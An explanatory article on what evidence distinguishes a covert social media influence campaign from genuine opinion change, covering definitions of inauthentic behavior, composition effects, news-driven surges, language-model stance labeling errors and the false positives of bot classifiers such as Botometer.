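# Telling a disinformation campaign from genuine opinion change on social media: what counts as evidence

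## What it means to say a campaign changed online opinion

An online influence campaign is a planned effort by one directing party, working through several accounts, to change what other people see or think. Governments, companies, political groups and people with something to sell run them. *Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025) reviewed 83 studies on the subject. Many campaigns hide who is behind them, which makes them hard to spot and easy to allege. When opinion on social media changes quickly, someone often blames bots or paid posters.

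A hypothetical supermarket chain usually draws about 1,000 critical posts a week on one platform. One week the count reaches 2,000, and the managing director tells a reporter that bots are responsible. That statement contains five claims, and each needs its own proof.

1. The shift is real. Criticism did double, and the rise is more than a quirk of how somebody searched for posts or counted them.
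2. Inauthentic accounts took part. Some of the accounts posting the criticism misrepresented who was behind them.
3. A named party ran those accounts: a competitor, say, or a foreign government. Researchers call this step attribution.
4. Real people saw the posts.
5. Without those accounts, the shift would not have happened.

An investigator can prove the second claim without proving the third, since a fake profile rarely leads straight to its owner. A journalist can unmask an operator whose posts almost nobody read. The fifth claim is the hardest to prove because it depends on what would have happened that week without the fake accounts. Suppose these accounts wrote 100 of the 1,000 extra posts. The director would have to show that they caused other people to write the remaining 900. Now suppose the fake accounts wrote all 1,000. The director would be right that they doubled the number of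 posts, even if no customer read one or changed their mind. A sentiment shift is a change over time in the measured share or tone of posts for or against something, so it doesn't by itself show that anybody's opinion changed.

### Bots, trolls and paid friends

Technically, a bot is an account that posts under software control, but people often use the word much more loosely. For *You are a Bot!* (2023), Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner collected some 22 million English-language Twitter replies containing the word, posted between 2007 and 2022, and identified more than 9 million in which one user accused another of being a bot. Up to 2016, the terms most closely associated with "bot" in these accusations included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they were "troll", "idiot" and "moron", joined in 2018 by "russian" and "shill". Thirteen of the twenty largest groups of posts that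 drew the accusation in 2021 concerned political disputes.

The same study compared accusations with the scores of Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account looks. Among accounts that at least two people had accused, the number of accusers rose slightly with the score before 2017 (a correlation of 0.23) and barely at all afterwards (0.08). Botometer also makes mistakes, so we can't work out from these figures how many of the accusers were wrong. But with correlations this low, accusations from many users are very weak evidence that an account is automated.

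Whether an account is automated doesn't determine whether it is deceptive. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) defines authenticity as the extent to which users or groups correctly represent themselves to others. By that definition, a bot that announces train delays and labels itself a bot is authentic. The word "troll" often means anyone who provokes strangers for fun, but in connection with campaigns it means a person who posts under a false identity on someone else's behalf. Such an account is inauthentic even though no automation is involved. A paid collaborator, by contrast, is a real, identifiable person who posts for undisclosed payment.

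Astroturfing means making a directed effort look like spontaneous public support. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who received a flood of letters against an alcohol tax in 1985 and reportedly remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Coordinated inauthentic behavior, originally Facebook's term, means accounts acting together while deceiving others about who they are. By contrast, "organic" posts come from real people giving their own views, whether or not they organize with others.

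### Where the definitions strain

Fans are a good first test case because they often post in unison. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of otome games (romance stories aimed mainly at women), flagged 191 clusters of posts with features a disinformation researcher would recognize, such as near-identical wording, tight timing, accounts with little history and a single target. The study proposes using these signals only to choose what human moderators should look at first, which seems appropriately cautious. If the posters are real fans saying what they think, the activity is organic, even if it is ugly and well coordinated. It would not be organic if ten fans posed as two hundred. As *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out, activists can coordinate and still be authentic, while one ill-intentioned person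 with a single fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone.

Party volunteers who post wording from headquarters are harder to classify. In September 2020 Twitter and Facebook removed or suspended accounts linked to Turning Point Action, a conservative US group, after *The Washington Post* reported that the users' comments were part of an effort the group was directing. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, objected that supporters had posted to order before. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes her description of enlisting supporters as "a routine campaign practice", and reports that Facebook's own definition requires fake accounts. Such an effort is a campaign, since one party directs many accounts. If the volunteers post under their own names and believe what they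 post, the accounts are authentic, but it is still astroturfing if the party hides its part so that the posts pass for a spontaneous outcry. A campaign can therefore include organic posts, and an accuser who has shown that someone handed out a script still has to say what was deceptive about it.

Suppose an influencer posting under their real name truly dislikes the supermarket, and a rival secretly pays them to say so. Alloing and colleagues would count paid participants as an inauthentic public. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, this influencer's posts would not count as coordinated inauthentic behavior, a category reserved for operations centered on false identities. Hiding the payment deceives the audience, and that deception is worth exposing. Its bearing on the fifth claim is less certain, because the influencer might have posted the same complaint without being paid.

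Alloing and colleagues classify such cases by whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the participants are who they appear to be. Friends of Glass presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favor of glass bottles. Its supporters were genuine, but it hid the fact that a public relations agency ran it for the bottle makers. A set of tweets opposing a union, supposedly from Amazon employees, openly served the company's interest, but it was doubtful that the employees were real. The Canadian telecommunications company Bell failed on both counts in 2014, when it encouraged staff to praise its new apps in the Apple and Google stores and concealed its role. It later paid a fine.

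### True statements from a hidden source

The last hard case is a network of fake accounts that only links to accurate news stories. Investigators don't consider such a network innocent, because it misleads people about who is speaking, or how many, even though "disinformation" is usually taken to mean deliberate falsehood. Gleicher (2019) wrote *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* as Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, after a year in which the company had removed more than 50 networks. It states that most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if it came from authentic users.

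Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, treat content as only one part of a campaign. They ask whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether their actions show coordination, and whether all this goes undisclosed. Bots that openly spread sound public health advice are inauthentic and coordinated, yet the researchers rate them unlikely to be strategic misrepresentation, their term for deliberate, undisclosed distortion. They give the same rating to users who all react at once to a divisive news event. They rate an influencer who hides a commercial motive behind bad health advice "possibly", and reserve "definitely" for a disguised campaign that uses bots to push careless content and passes for a grassroots movement. These ratings are judgments, not measured frequencies, but the scheme shows why fact-checking the posts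 would not show the supermarket's director whether a campaign was behind them. The posts might correctly accuse the chain of underpaying its staff even if a competitor wrote half of them, and a false rumor can spread entirely through customers who believe it.

### The quarrel over "inauthentic"

Companies first used "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as a category for enforcement, and scholars later adopted it (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, 2026). Many of those scholars are now dissatisfied with it.

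One complaint about the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" is that it draws a sharp line where there is only a continuum. The legal scholar douek (2020) wrote in *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that deciding where they begin takes a value judgment. Overdorf and Schwartz (2020), in *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, make a related point with a plot borrowed from the novel *Ender's Game*, in which two siblings secretly run two invented commentators who debate each other. In the paper's version, one commentator is left-wing and the other right-wing, they argue their way to a reconciliation, and readers who could easily guess that the names are false don't mind. The siblings' conduct is coordinated and inauthentic, but knowing that tells us little about whether they did harm. Overdorf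 and Schwartz conclude that there is no sound basis for treating every fake account as malicious.

In *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, Rogers and Righetti (2025) could not separate authentic from inauthentic coordination by sharing behavior alone and had to find out who the actors were. They looked for Facebook pages and groups that posted the same links within a minute of one another, and kept those that had done so with at least 23 links. This gave them nineteen networks. One was an influence operation, a set of anonymous Czech pages. Others included media groups circulating news stories, networks promoting online gambling, and a network of open supporters of the Mexican politician Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The search started from accounts that had shared links fact-checkers had marked as problematic, so the mix cannot be generalized to Facebook as a whole.

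A second complaint is that a company owns the category and can redefine it. In 2018 Facebook applied it to groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing, which included spam networks. Rogers and Righetti describe how the focus narrowed to "adversarial" actors. Meta has also broadened the policy. Its change log shows that an earlier version required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", a condition the current version omits. The company's takedown totals from different years were therefore counted under different rules. Hurcombe and colleagues (2025) analyzed 181 of the company's announcements in *The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom*. They argue that the term's vagueness has been useful to Meta, and that regulators in the European Union and Australia have since adopted the term.

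Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, would replace the term with "coordinated social media manipulation", the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to make content more visible and deceive audiences. They object that "inauthentic" covers both a false appearance and an intent to manipulate, when the intent is what matters. A dissident, for example, may use a pseudonym without intending to manipulate anyone. But intent is even harder to observe than identity, and Overdorf and Schwartz knew of no reliable indicator of it in platform data. For the director's second claim, it is enough to show that an account is "inauthentic" in the narrow factual sense that it misrepresents who is behind it. Motive and harm need separate evidence.

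### What else could have doubled the criticism

News is the obvious alternative explanation for a burst of similar posts. If a chain recalled a batch of baby food on Monday, thousands of people would have the same reason to complain on Tuesday, and many would link to the same article. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) treats this kind of emergent synchronization and engineered manipulation as distinct but interacting drivers of what people see. A competitor could still be inflating the reaction to a real recall.

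New participants can also produce a shift. A popular video might lead people who had never posted about the chain to start, and the average tone would fall without anyone changing their mind. Researchers call this a composition effect. The platform may also have changed its ranking, the rules that decide who sees which posts. Under Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* rule, for instance, the company shows posts to fewer people when it finds that their authors are artificially boosting them. Such changes can alter which posts users see and reply to without changing their opinions.

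Open organizing looks the most like a covert campaign. Rogers and Righetti mention animal rights groups that send instructions to a mailing list, whose members then flood a chosen page with coordinated messages. A union in a dispute with the supermarket could do the same publicly.

Finally, some fake accounts belong to spammers who have no interest in the supermarket. They may post about any popular subject in order to sell something, and a search for the chain's name will include their posts. Gleicher's team kept this financially motivated activity separate from its main category. But commercial and political motives can overlap, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, which cites campaigns that manipulated cryptocurrencies and one that lobbied for a coal mine.

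### How far a piece of evidence should move a suspicion

With this many rival explanations, it helps to ask how much more often a finding would turn up if the director were right than if the director were wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under the other.

Suppose that campaigns cause one surge in ten (the base rate), and that fake accounts appear in every manufactured surge and in 90% of organic ones. Out of 1,000 surges, 100 are manufactured and 900 are organic, so fake accounts appear in 100 manufactured surges and 810 organic ones. If an investigator finds fake accounts in a surge, the probability that it was manufactured rises only from 10% to about 11% (100 out of 910). The likelihood ratio is the rate of fake accounts in manufactured surges divided by the rate in organic ones, which is 1.00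 divided by 0.90, or roughly 1.1.

Now take evidence that would turn up in 60% of manufactured surges and only 2% of organic ones. It picks out 60 of the first group and 18 of the second, and 60 out of 78 is about 77%. The ratio is 30. The general rule works with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 30, become 30 to 9, which is the same 77%.

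These figures are illustrative, but most disputes with thousands of participants probably include some fake accounts. Overdorf and Schwartz cite Facebook's May 2019 report that it had taken down three billion fake accounts and that fakes made up five percent of monthly account activity.

The base rate matters as much as the ratio. If campaigns cause one surge in a hundred, the strong evidence raises the probability that a campaign caused this one to only about 23%. If the investigator started from the original 10% and searched properly for that evidence without finding it, the probability would fall to about 4%.

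Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only when the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. A single email to union members may produce both matching text and matching timing, in which case the timing adds little to the evidence from the text. Each ratio also applies only to the two explanations it compares. Identical wording may be thirty times more likely if there is a covert campaign than if customers are reacting separately to a recall, but no more likely than if a union emailed its members.

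## Measuring the shift and testing the news explanation

The first of the managing director's five claims is that criticism really rose. Checking it requires sorting thousands of posts by whether they are against the supermarket, for it or neither. Researchers increasingly use a language model to do this.

### Turning posts into a number

Sentiment classification sorts posts by tone, while stance detection sorts them by which side they take on a named target. A customer who writes "Heartbroken that my local branch is closing" is negative in tone but on the supermarket's side. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) therefore treats stance detection as a separate task that measuring tone cannot replace. Showing that the public turned against the supermarket requires measuring stance.

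Researchers usually label a sample by hand, write instructions for the model, and compare its labels with their own before using it on the rest. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) did this for 798 Reddit posts about data centers in *The Infrastructure Divide*. Two human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best of four language models reached 83% of that figure. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of tweets about ChatGPT, first tried several ready-made sentiment classifiers, but none agreed acceptably with human labels. It then got a kappa of 0.78 from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

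Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, studied a much larger dataset, 2.7 million Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war. Labeling them all with GPT-4o mini would have been expensive, so Oded used its labels to train a smaller classifier. Against hand labels, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and the smaller classifier scored 0.79 on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong labels and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. A single annotator labeled the test comments, so both scores measure agreement with one person's reading.

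High agreement doesn't show that the labeling rules were sensible. Koyama and colleagues counted any post reporting that a data center had been rejected as "against". That rule counts a person who shares such news with regret as an opponent, and a busy week of council votes raises measured opposition even if nobody's view changes. The researchers also grouped comments by the stance of the post above them. They found that opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as favorable ones, but some of those comments may have defended data centers, so the figure measures where people were arguing rather than which side they took. The favorable label was also questionable. When the researchers looked for reasons behind support, they kept only 12 of the 96 posts labeled favorable, because the others fit no theme or seemed mislabeled.

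### Errors that bend a trend

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random errors, which scatter in no particular direction, from systematic ones, which push the labels one way. Systematic errors can be large. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) gave three small open models 280 tweets about abortion. Human labelers had judged 67.5% of the tweets to be opposed, but the models labeled only 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9% that way, mostly because they called opposed tweets neutral. Rewording the instructions changed these figures but did not correct them. These models are far weaker than the best ones now available, but any classifier whose errors lean one way will skew the measured share of opinion.

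One of them, Zephyr, estimated that 43.0% of tweets in another test were hate speech, exactly the human figure. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the two errors happened to cancel out. They would not cancel out at another level. If the true share rose to 63% and the error rates stayed the same, the model would report

0.684 × 63% + 0.239 × 37% = 51.9%

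so a rise of 20 points would look like one of 9. Constant errors like these shrink a real shift, but they can't invent one. Error rates that change between one week and the next can.

Sarcasm could easily cause such a change, since people joke more during a scandal. A classifier that takes "Loving the free salmonella" for praise will understate criticism most in the week when criticism peaks. *Sarc7* (2025) reports that language models are generally poor at classifying sarcasm. The error analysis in *Commander-GPT* (2025) found that models often relied on the literal wording rather than the implied tone, and that some treated hashtags as a sign of sarcasm. Newer models may well do better, and an investigator can test this by checking how they classify some jokes by hand.

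Statisticians can correct for a classifier's errors by labeling a random sample by hand, measuring how far the classifier's average is off, and adjusting the total. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses this approach, assuming that the errors stay constant over the study period. The correction is useful even for a good classifier, because labels that appear highly accurate can still distort an estimate, as *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) points out. But in a before-and-after comparison, the errors may differ between the two weeks, so the investigator needs enough hand-labeled posts from each week to correct its estimate separately.

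The choice of search terms can also produce an apparent shift. If critics of the supermarket coin a boycott hashtag in week two and the investigator adds it to the search, week two will contain more critics partly because the search was changed to find them. Filters can also affect the result. Koyama and colleagues dropped posts with no comments and short posts with little engagement, so views that nobody responded to were less likely to be counted. The safest approach is to fix the terms and filters before looking at the results, then check whether the shift still appears with a different reasonable list of terms.

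Missing posts can also distort the measurement. Twitter researchers have often shared only tweet IDs, so anyone who repeats a study later can retrieve only the tweets that are still online. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that account suspensions were the main cause of the removals that skew such datasets. This is a particular problem when the dispute is about fake accounts. If the platform has already suspended them, a late download will make the surge look smaller and more organic than it was.

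### Changed minds or changed participants

This example assumes that the labels are perfect. On one platform, 1,000 people post about the supermarket in week one and 1,500 in week two, and 600 people post in both weeks. In week one, 40% of those 600 are negative, the same share as among the other 400.

| | People | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Week two, returning | 600 | 258 | 43% |
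| Week two, new | 900 | 630 | 70% |
| Week two, total | 1,500 | 888 | 59.2% |

Negativity rose by 19.2 points overall, but by only 3 points among people present in both weeks. They make up 40% of the week-two total, so their change contributes 1.2 points. Newcomers make up the other 60% and are 30 points more negative than the week-one average, so they contribute 18 points. Nearly all of the shift is therefore a composition effect, meaning that it comes from a change in who was measured.

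Whether even the 3 points reflect changed opinions depends on what the returning posters thought before. If 43% of them had already been negative in week one, none of the rise would have come from people changing sides. The supermarket's fans and milder critics would have been more likely to stop posting. An investigator therefore has to compare the same accounts in both weeks, rather than the returning group with the old average.

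A composition effect doesn't prove that the newcomers already disliked the supermarket. Some of the 900 may have been happy customers until Monday. The week-one posts contain no information about them, so we can't tell a newly angry customer from a long-standing critic who now had a reason to post. Earlier posts by the same people might help, as would a survey that had asked their opinion before Monday.

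Election pollsters have run into the same problem. After Barack Obama's poor first debate against Mitt Romney in October 2012, Obama's lead in the polls vanished, and commentators concluded that voters had switched. In Pew Research surveys, he led by 51% to 42% in September and was tied at 46% after the debate. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) noticed in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell over that period, from 47% to 42%. Unless the debate had altered people's memories, the mix of people answering had changed.

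To find out, the researchers studied 83,283 users of the Xbox gaming platform who had answered at least one survey before the debate and had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they signed up. The wider panel was 93% male and much younger than the electorate, so the researchers divided voters into cells by age, sex, race, education and state, estimated support in each cell, and weighted the cells by their share of the electorate. This reproduced the famous swing, with Obama losing six points in four days. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, the loss shrank to between two and three points. The rest of the apparent loss came from Democrats becoming less willing to take the survey. An estimated 0.5% of the electorate switched from Obama to Romney around the debate, and 0.2% switched from Romney to Obama.

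A second panel supports this reading. The RAND research institute paid the same 3,666 people to answer questions every week, and about 80% responded, so a setback for one candidate had little effect on who took part. Its results swung much less than Pew's. *Don't believe the bounce* (Gelman, 2016) described the same pattern after that year's party conventions, when each party's supporters became more willing to answer pollsters just after their own event.

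Social media should be more vulnerable to this effect than polls, because everyone who posts has chosen to speak, while pollsters also contact people who have no strong wish to talk.

### Taking out the suspected accounts

Suppose an investigator flags 100 of the negative newcomers as fake. The removal test recalculates the shift without them. That leaves 788 negative posters out of 1,400, or 56.3%, which is still 16.3 points above week one. The flagged accounts directly added only 2.9 of the 19.2 points. The investigator would have to remove 480 of the 630 negative newcomers to return to the week-one level of 40%.

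This calculation is very useful, and an accuser who has a list of fake accounts should do it. The result depends, however, on whether one counts accounts or posts. If each of the 100 fake accounts wrote 20 posts and everyone else wrote one, the fakes would have written 2,000 of the 3,400 posts in week two. Measured by posts, 82% of week two would be negative, and removing the fakes would bring that down to 56.3%. A campaign may therefore write most of the posts while barely changing the share of accounts that are negative, so a careful report gives both figures. It also shows how the result changes if some flagged accounts are real or some fake ones were missed, since every method of flagging makes mistakes.

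The removal test doesn't detect the influence of fake accounts on real users. If 300 genuine customers joined in because the fake posts made outrage look popular, their posts remain in the data after the fakes are removed, and the test counts them as part of the organic surge. A shift that survives removal is good evidence against the claim that fake accounts wrote most of the criticism, but determining whether they provoked real users into writing it requires a different kind of evidence.

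### How much talk news can cause

Anyone who blames a campaign should first ask whether news could have caused a surge of that size. This is hard to tell from ordinary data because editors choose stories they expect people to talk about anyway. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to let them pick the publication date at random.

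Forty-eight mostly small American outlets took part in the project. For each experiment, two to five of them agreed to write about a subject within a broad policy area such as immigration or water. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly picked one for the articles to run in. The other week served as the comparison. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

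On the first day, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts in the whole policy area by 19.4%. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume or 10.4% of a week's. The effect had nearly disappeared by the sixth day. The number of different people posting also rose, by 23.9% on the first day, which makes it less likely that bots or a few regular posters caused the increase. It also means that news changes who takes part, which can produce a composition effect.

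The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles. King and colleagues noted that individuals may or may not have been persuaded, and a later project involving King gives some reason not to assume that they were. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with the German news site Focus Online, each with more than 3,000 participants. Publishing true rather than false news had a large effect on what readers knew but approximately none, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes or policy preferences. The two projects measured different things, but together they are consistent with the idea that news gets people talking more readily than it changes their minds.

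About three small outlets, publishing on a date they did not choose, raised a week's discussion by a tenth. A national newspaper with a real scoop can have a much larger effect. King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day after a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water. That comparison wasn't randomized, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it would not be unusual for complaints to double after a widely reported baby food recall.

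### The shape and timing of a burst

Some investigators hope to recognize a campaign from the curve of activity over time, an idea with respectable theory behind it. In *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, Crane and Sornette (2008) studied daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos and asked whether each burst came from an outside shock or from people passing the video on. Searches for "tsunami" in December 2004 show the pattern of an outside shock, a sudden peak and a slow decline. By contrast, searches for a Harry Potter film built up before the release and fell away almost symmetrically afterwards.

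In their model, views at any moment come from two sources:

views now = views from outside causes + views triggered by earlier viewers

Each viewer influences some number of others, who watch the video after a delay that is usually short but occasionally very long. If viewers bring in well under one new viewer each, on average, interest dies out quickly. If the number is close to one, the video keeps spreading through many generations of viewers. The researchers derived from this that views should decline after the peak in proportion to 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak and p depends on the type of burst.

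| Type of burst | Typical p | Views on day 10 as a share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock that doesn't spread | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock that spreads | 0.6 | 25% |
| Gradual internal spread | 0.2 | 63% |

About 90% of the videos had no burst to explain. The other half a million or so clustered around these three values of p, and the videos with the slowest decline had grown most before their peak, as the model predicted.

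News and a paid campaign are both outside shocks. A recall on Monday and 500 hired posters starting work on Monday would each produce a sudden peak. Crane and Sornette give spam as one possible cause of bursts that don't spread, but a dull news story would fade just as quickly. A patient operator could also imitate gradual spread by adding a few accounts each day. A sudden burst therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a campaign versus news, so it should barely change how much anyone suspects a campaign. It does count against the idea that criticism spread slowly from customer to customer.

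More detailed data can do better. *Detection of Promoted Social Media Campaigns* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues) and a longer version, *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), describe a program built to separate hashtags that advertisers had paid Twitter to promote from those that became popular unaided. The data covered 75 promoted trends and 852 organic ones from early 2013. Some trends from the two groups had very similar volume curves, so the program used 487 features, covering wording, emotion, timing, the accounts involved and the links between them. At the moment a hashtag began trending, the program scored a promoted one higher than an organic one about 75% of the time. With data from after that point, it did so around 95% of the time.

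This is impressive, but the advertisers weren't hiding. Twitter labeled their hashtags as promoted, which is how the researchers knew the right answers, and a covert operator trying to look organic might be much harder to catch. The program's mistakes included classing #madmen and #watchsuitstonight as promoted when the official label was organic, but television and radio had been advertising both. The program had arguably detected promotion that the labels missed, though it couldn't establish that anyone had been deceived.

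Timing has a similar weakness. If complaints begin an hour after a news report, the report is an obvious explanation, but a competitor who wanted to damage the supermarket would have good reason to wait for a recall. The news would then explain when the surge happened, but the campaign would have added to its size. Journalists may also report on an online outcry that somebody manufactured. Yet if the complaints came before the first article, the first people to post may have been parents with a bad jar of baby food.

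An investigator can still test the news explanation by checking whether the posts link to the story or repeat its details, and whether a rival chain selling the same product had a similar surge. Past recalls give some idea of the normal response. Koyama and colleagues traced the five phrases with the most engagement in posts opposing data centers to just three news stories. They also compared the volume of Reddit posts with Google searches for "data center", and both rose sharply in 2025. Searches are a helpful check because they include people who never post, though they show only interest, not which side someone is on.

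### Polls as an outside check

A representative poll includes people who never post, and fake accounts can't easily get into its sample. If posts turned sharply negative while a good poll stayed flat, the most likely explanation is that different people were speaking up or that someone was faking the shift. If the poll moved too, some opinion probably did change, but the poll alone isn't enough to distinguish the effect of a campaign from that of the news.

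Polls also have faults. Gelman and colleagues put Pew's typical response rate at under 10%, and *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) notes that polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020. Wording and sponsorship also affect results. Koyama and colleagues cite two surveys on data centers that lean in opposite directions. It isn't obvious how closely posts and polls should agree, so the project behind *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) set out to compare views of COVID-19 measures on Twitter with representative surveys.

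*PoSSUM* (2025) describes a newer way to poll social media users without asking them questions. Language models infer users' likely survey answers from their posts, then adjust the sample to resemble the population. The paper argues that the results are on a par with those of traditional polls. This may be a good way to study opinion, but it is a poor check on a suspected campaign because it relies on the same sort of posts that the campaign would have contaminated.

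Polls are hard to use here because a surge may last only days and nobody will have polled the week before. Even if someone had, two random samples of 1,000 people can easily differ by four points by chance. Such polls could rule out a 19-point shift in public opinion of the supermarket, but they couldn't reliably detect a 3-point shift.

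## Judging single accounts: bot scores and their errors

The removal test requires a list of suspect accounts, and nobody can compile one entirely by hand on a large platform. Researchers and commercial firms therefore use bot classifiers, programs that estimate from an account's public activity how likely the account is to be run by software.

### From a score to a headline

Developers train a bot classifier on accounts that have already been labeled "bot" or "human." They turn each account into a list of numbers called features, such as how often it posts or when it was created, and the program looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups. Botometer, for years the standard tool for Twitter, used more than 1,000 features and a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose classifications are combined into a score from 0 to 1. To count bots, a researcher has to choose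 a cut-off and treat every account above it as a bot.

The labels in its training data limit what a classifier can learn. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that Botometer's training data in 2019 contained 57,155 accounts labeled as bots and 30,853 labeled as human. The largest group of "bots" came from a study of spammy accounts in 2009 and 2010, whose researchers hadn't claimed that the accounts were automated.

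Suppose the supermarket's managing director runs a classifier over 10,000 accounts that criticized the chain, 500 of which are bots. The classifier catches 80% of the bots, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the human accounts (its false positive rate).

| | Accounts | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 500 | 400 |
| Humans | 9,500 | 950 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,350 |

The director would announce that 13.5% of the critics are bots, when the true figure is 5% and most of the flagged accounts belong to people. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.80 divided by 0.10), so it raises the odds that an account is a bot from 1 to 19 to only 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. If there were no bots, the tool would still flag 1,000 accounts.

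Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (share of bots caught − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the right answer. But the correction doesn't identify which 400 of the flagged accounts are bots, and it is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the tool flags 13% of the humans in this discussion, the same 13.5% implies that fewer than 1% of the accounts are bots. If it flags only 5% of the humans, about 11% of the accounts are bots. The error rates therefore have to come from hand-checking accounts in the same discussion, because figures from a developer's test data may be several points off.

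A surge of newcomers makes this worse. A tool might wrongly flag 8% of regular posters and 25% of newcomers, whose accounts have little history. If newcomers go from 10% to 60% of posters after a food recall, the flagged share rises from 9.7% to 18.2% even if none of the posters is a bot. The director would see the share of "bots" nearly double in the same week as the criticism, and would probably take that as proof of a campaign.

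### Testing Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 Twitter accounts over three months in 2019. They deliberately chose mostly easy cases. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. They also included accounts that Botometer's developers had labeled. They then resampled the data so that 15% of the accounts were bots, matching an existing estimate of the share across Twitter.

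With a strict cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used, 41% of the flagged accounts were human and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. These figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, but humans far outnumbered bots, so even this low error rate put many humans among the flagged accounts. They also imply that a researcher using this cut-off would have reported about 5% bots in a population with 15%.

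Scores also changed from day to day. During the three months, 27% of the bots in the largest self-declared group scored above the 0.76 cut-off on some days and below it on others, so a study's result could depend partly on when researchers ran the tool. Botometer also did much worse when the human accounts in the comparison belonged to German politicians. At the same cut-off, 76% of the accounts it flagged were human.

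The best-known figures about Botometer come from other tests. Kreil, a German data journalist, posted them online with the raw data, and they later appeared in his paper with Gallwitz. In April 2018, with a cut-off of 0.5, the tool classed 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That month, the tool classed 17.7% of journalists at the news agency Reuters as bots. Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online communities, quotes the Congress and Reuters results together without dates, so its readers can't tell that the Congress figure had fallen to almost zero by the time Kreil measured the Reuters one. That fall doesn't show that Botometer had improved for everyone else, since in the May 2019 tests it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates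 and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa, and missed 60.7% of a collection of real bots.

Politicians and laureates are unusual users, so Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected accounts from the kind of data that researchers study. One paper had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated its method in May 2019, with the same bot-score cut-off of 0.76, 51.8% of the followers, or 270,572 accounts, were classified as bots. They examined 109 of these accounts, taken at regular intervals from the list, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once.

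A second paper, about vaccine tweets, had counted almost 198,000 bots and shared its list. Of the 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. These included a pediatric nurse practitioner, a trauma surgery specialist and an agricultural newspaper in Wisconsin. At least two were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal for a dog that needed a blood donor, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used some automation, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs, but none spread criticism of vaccines.

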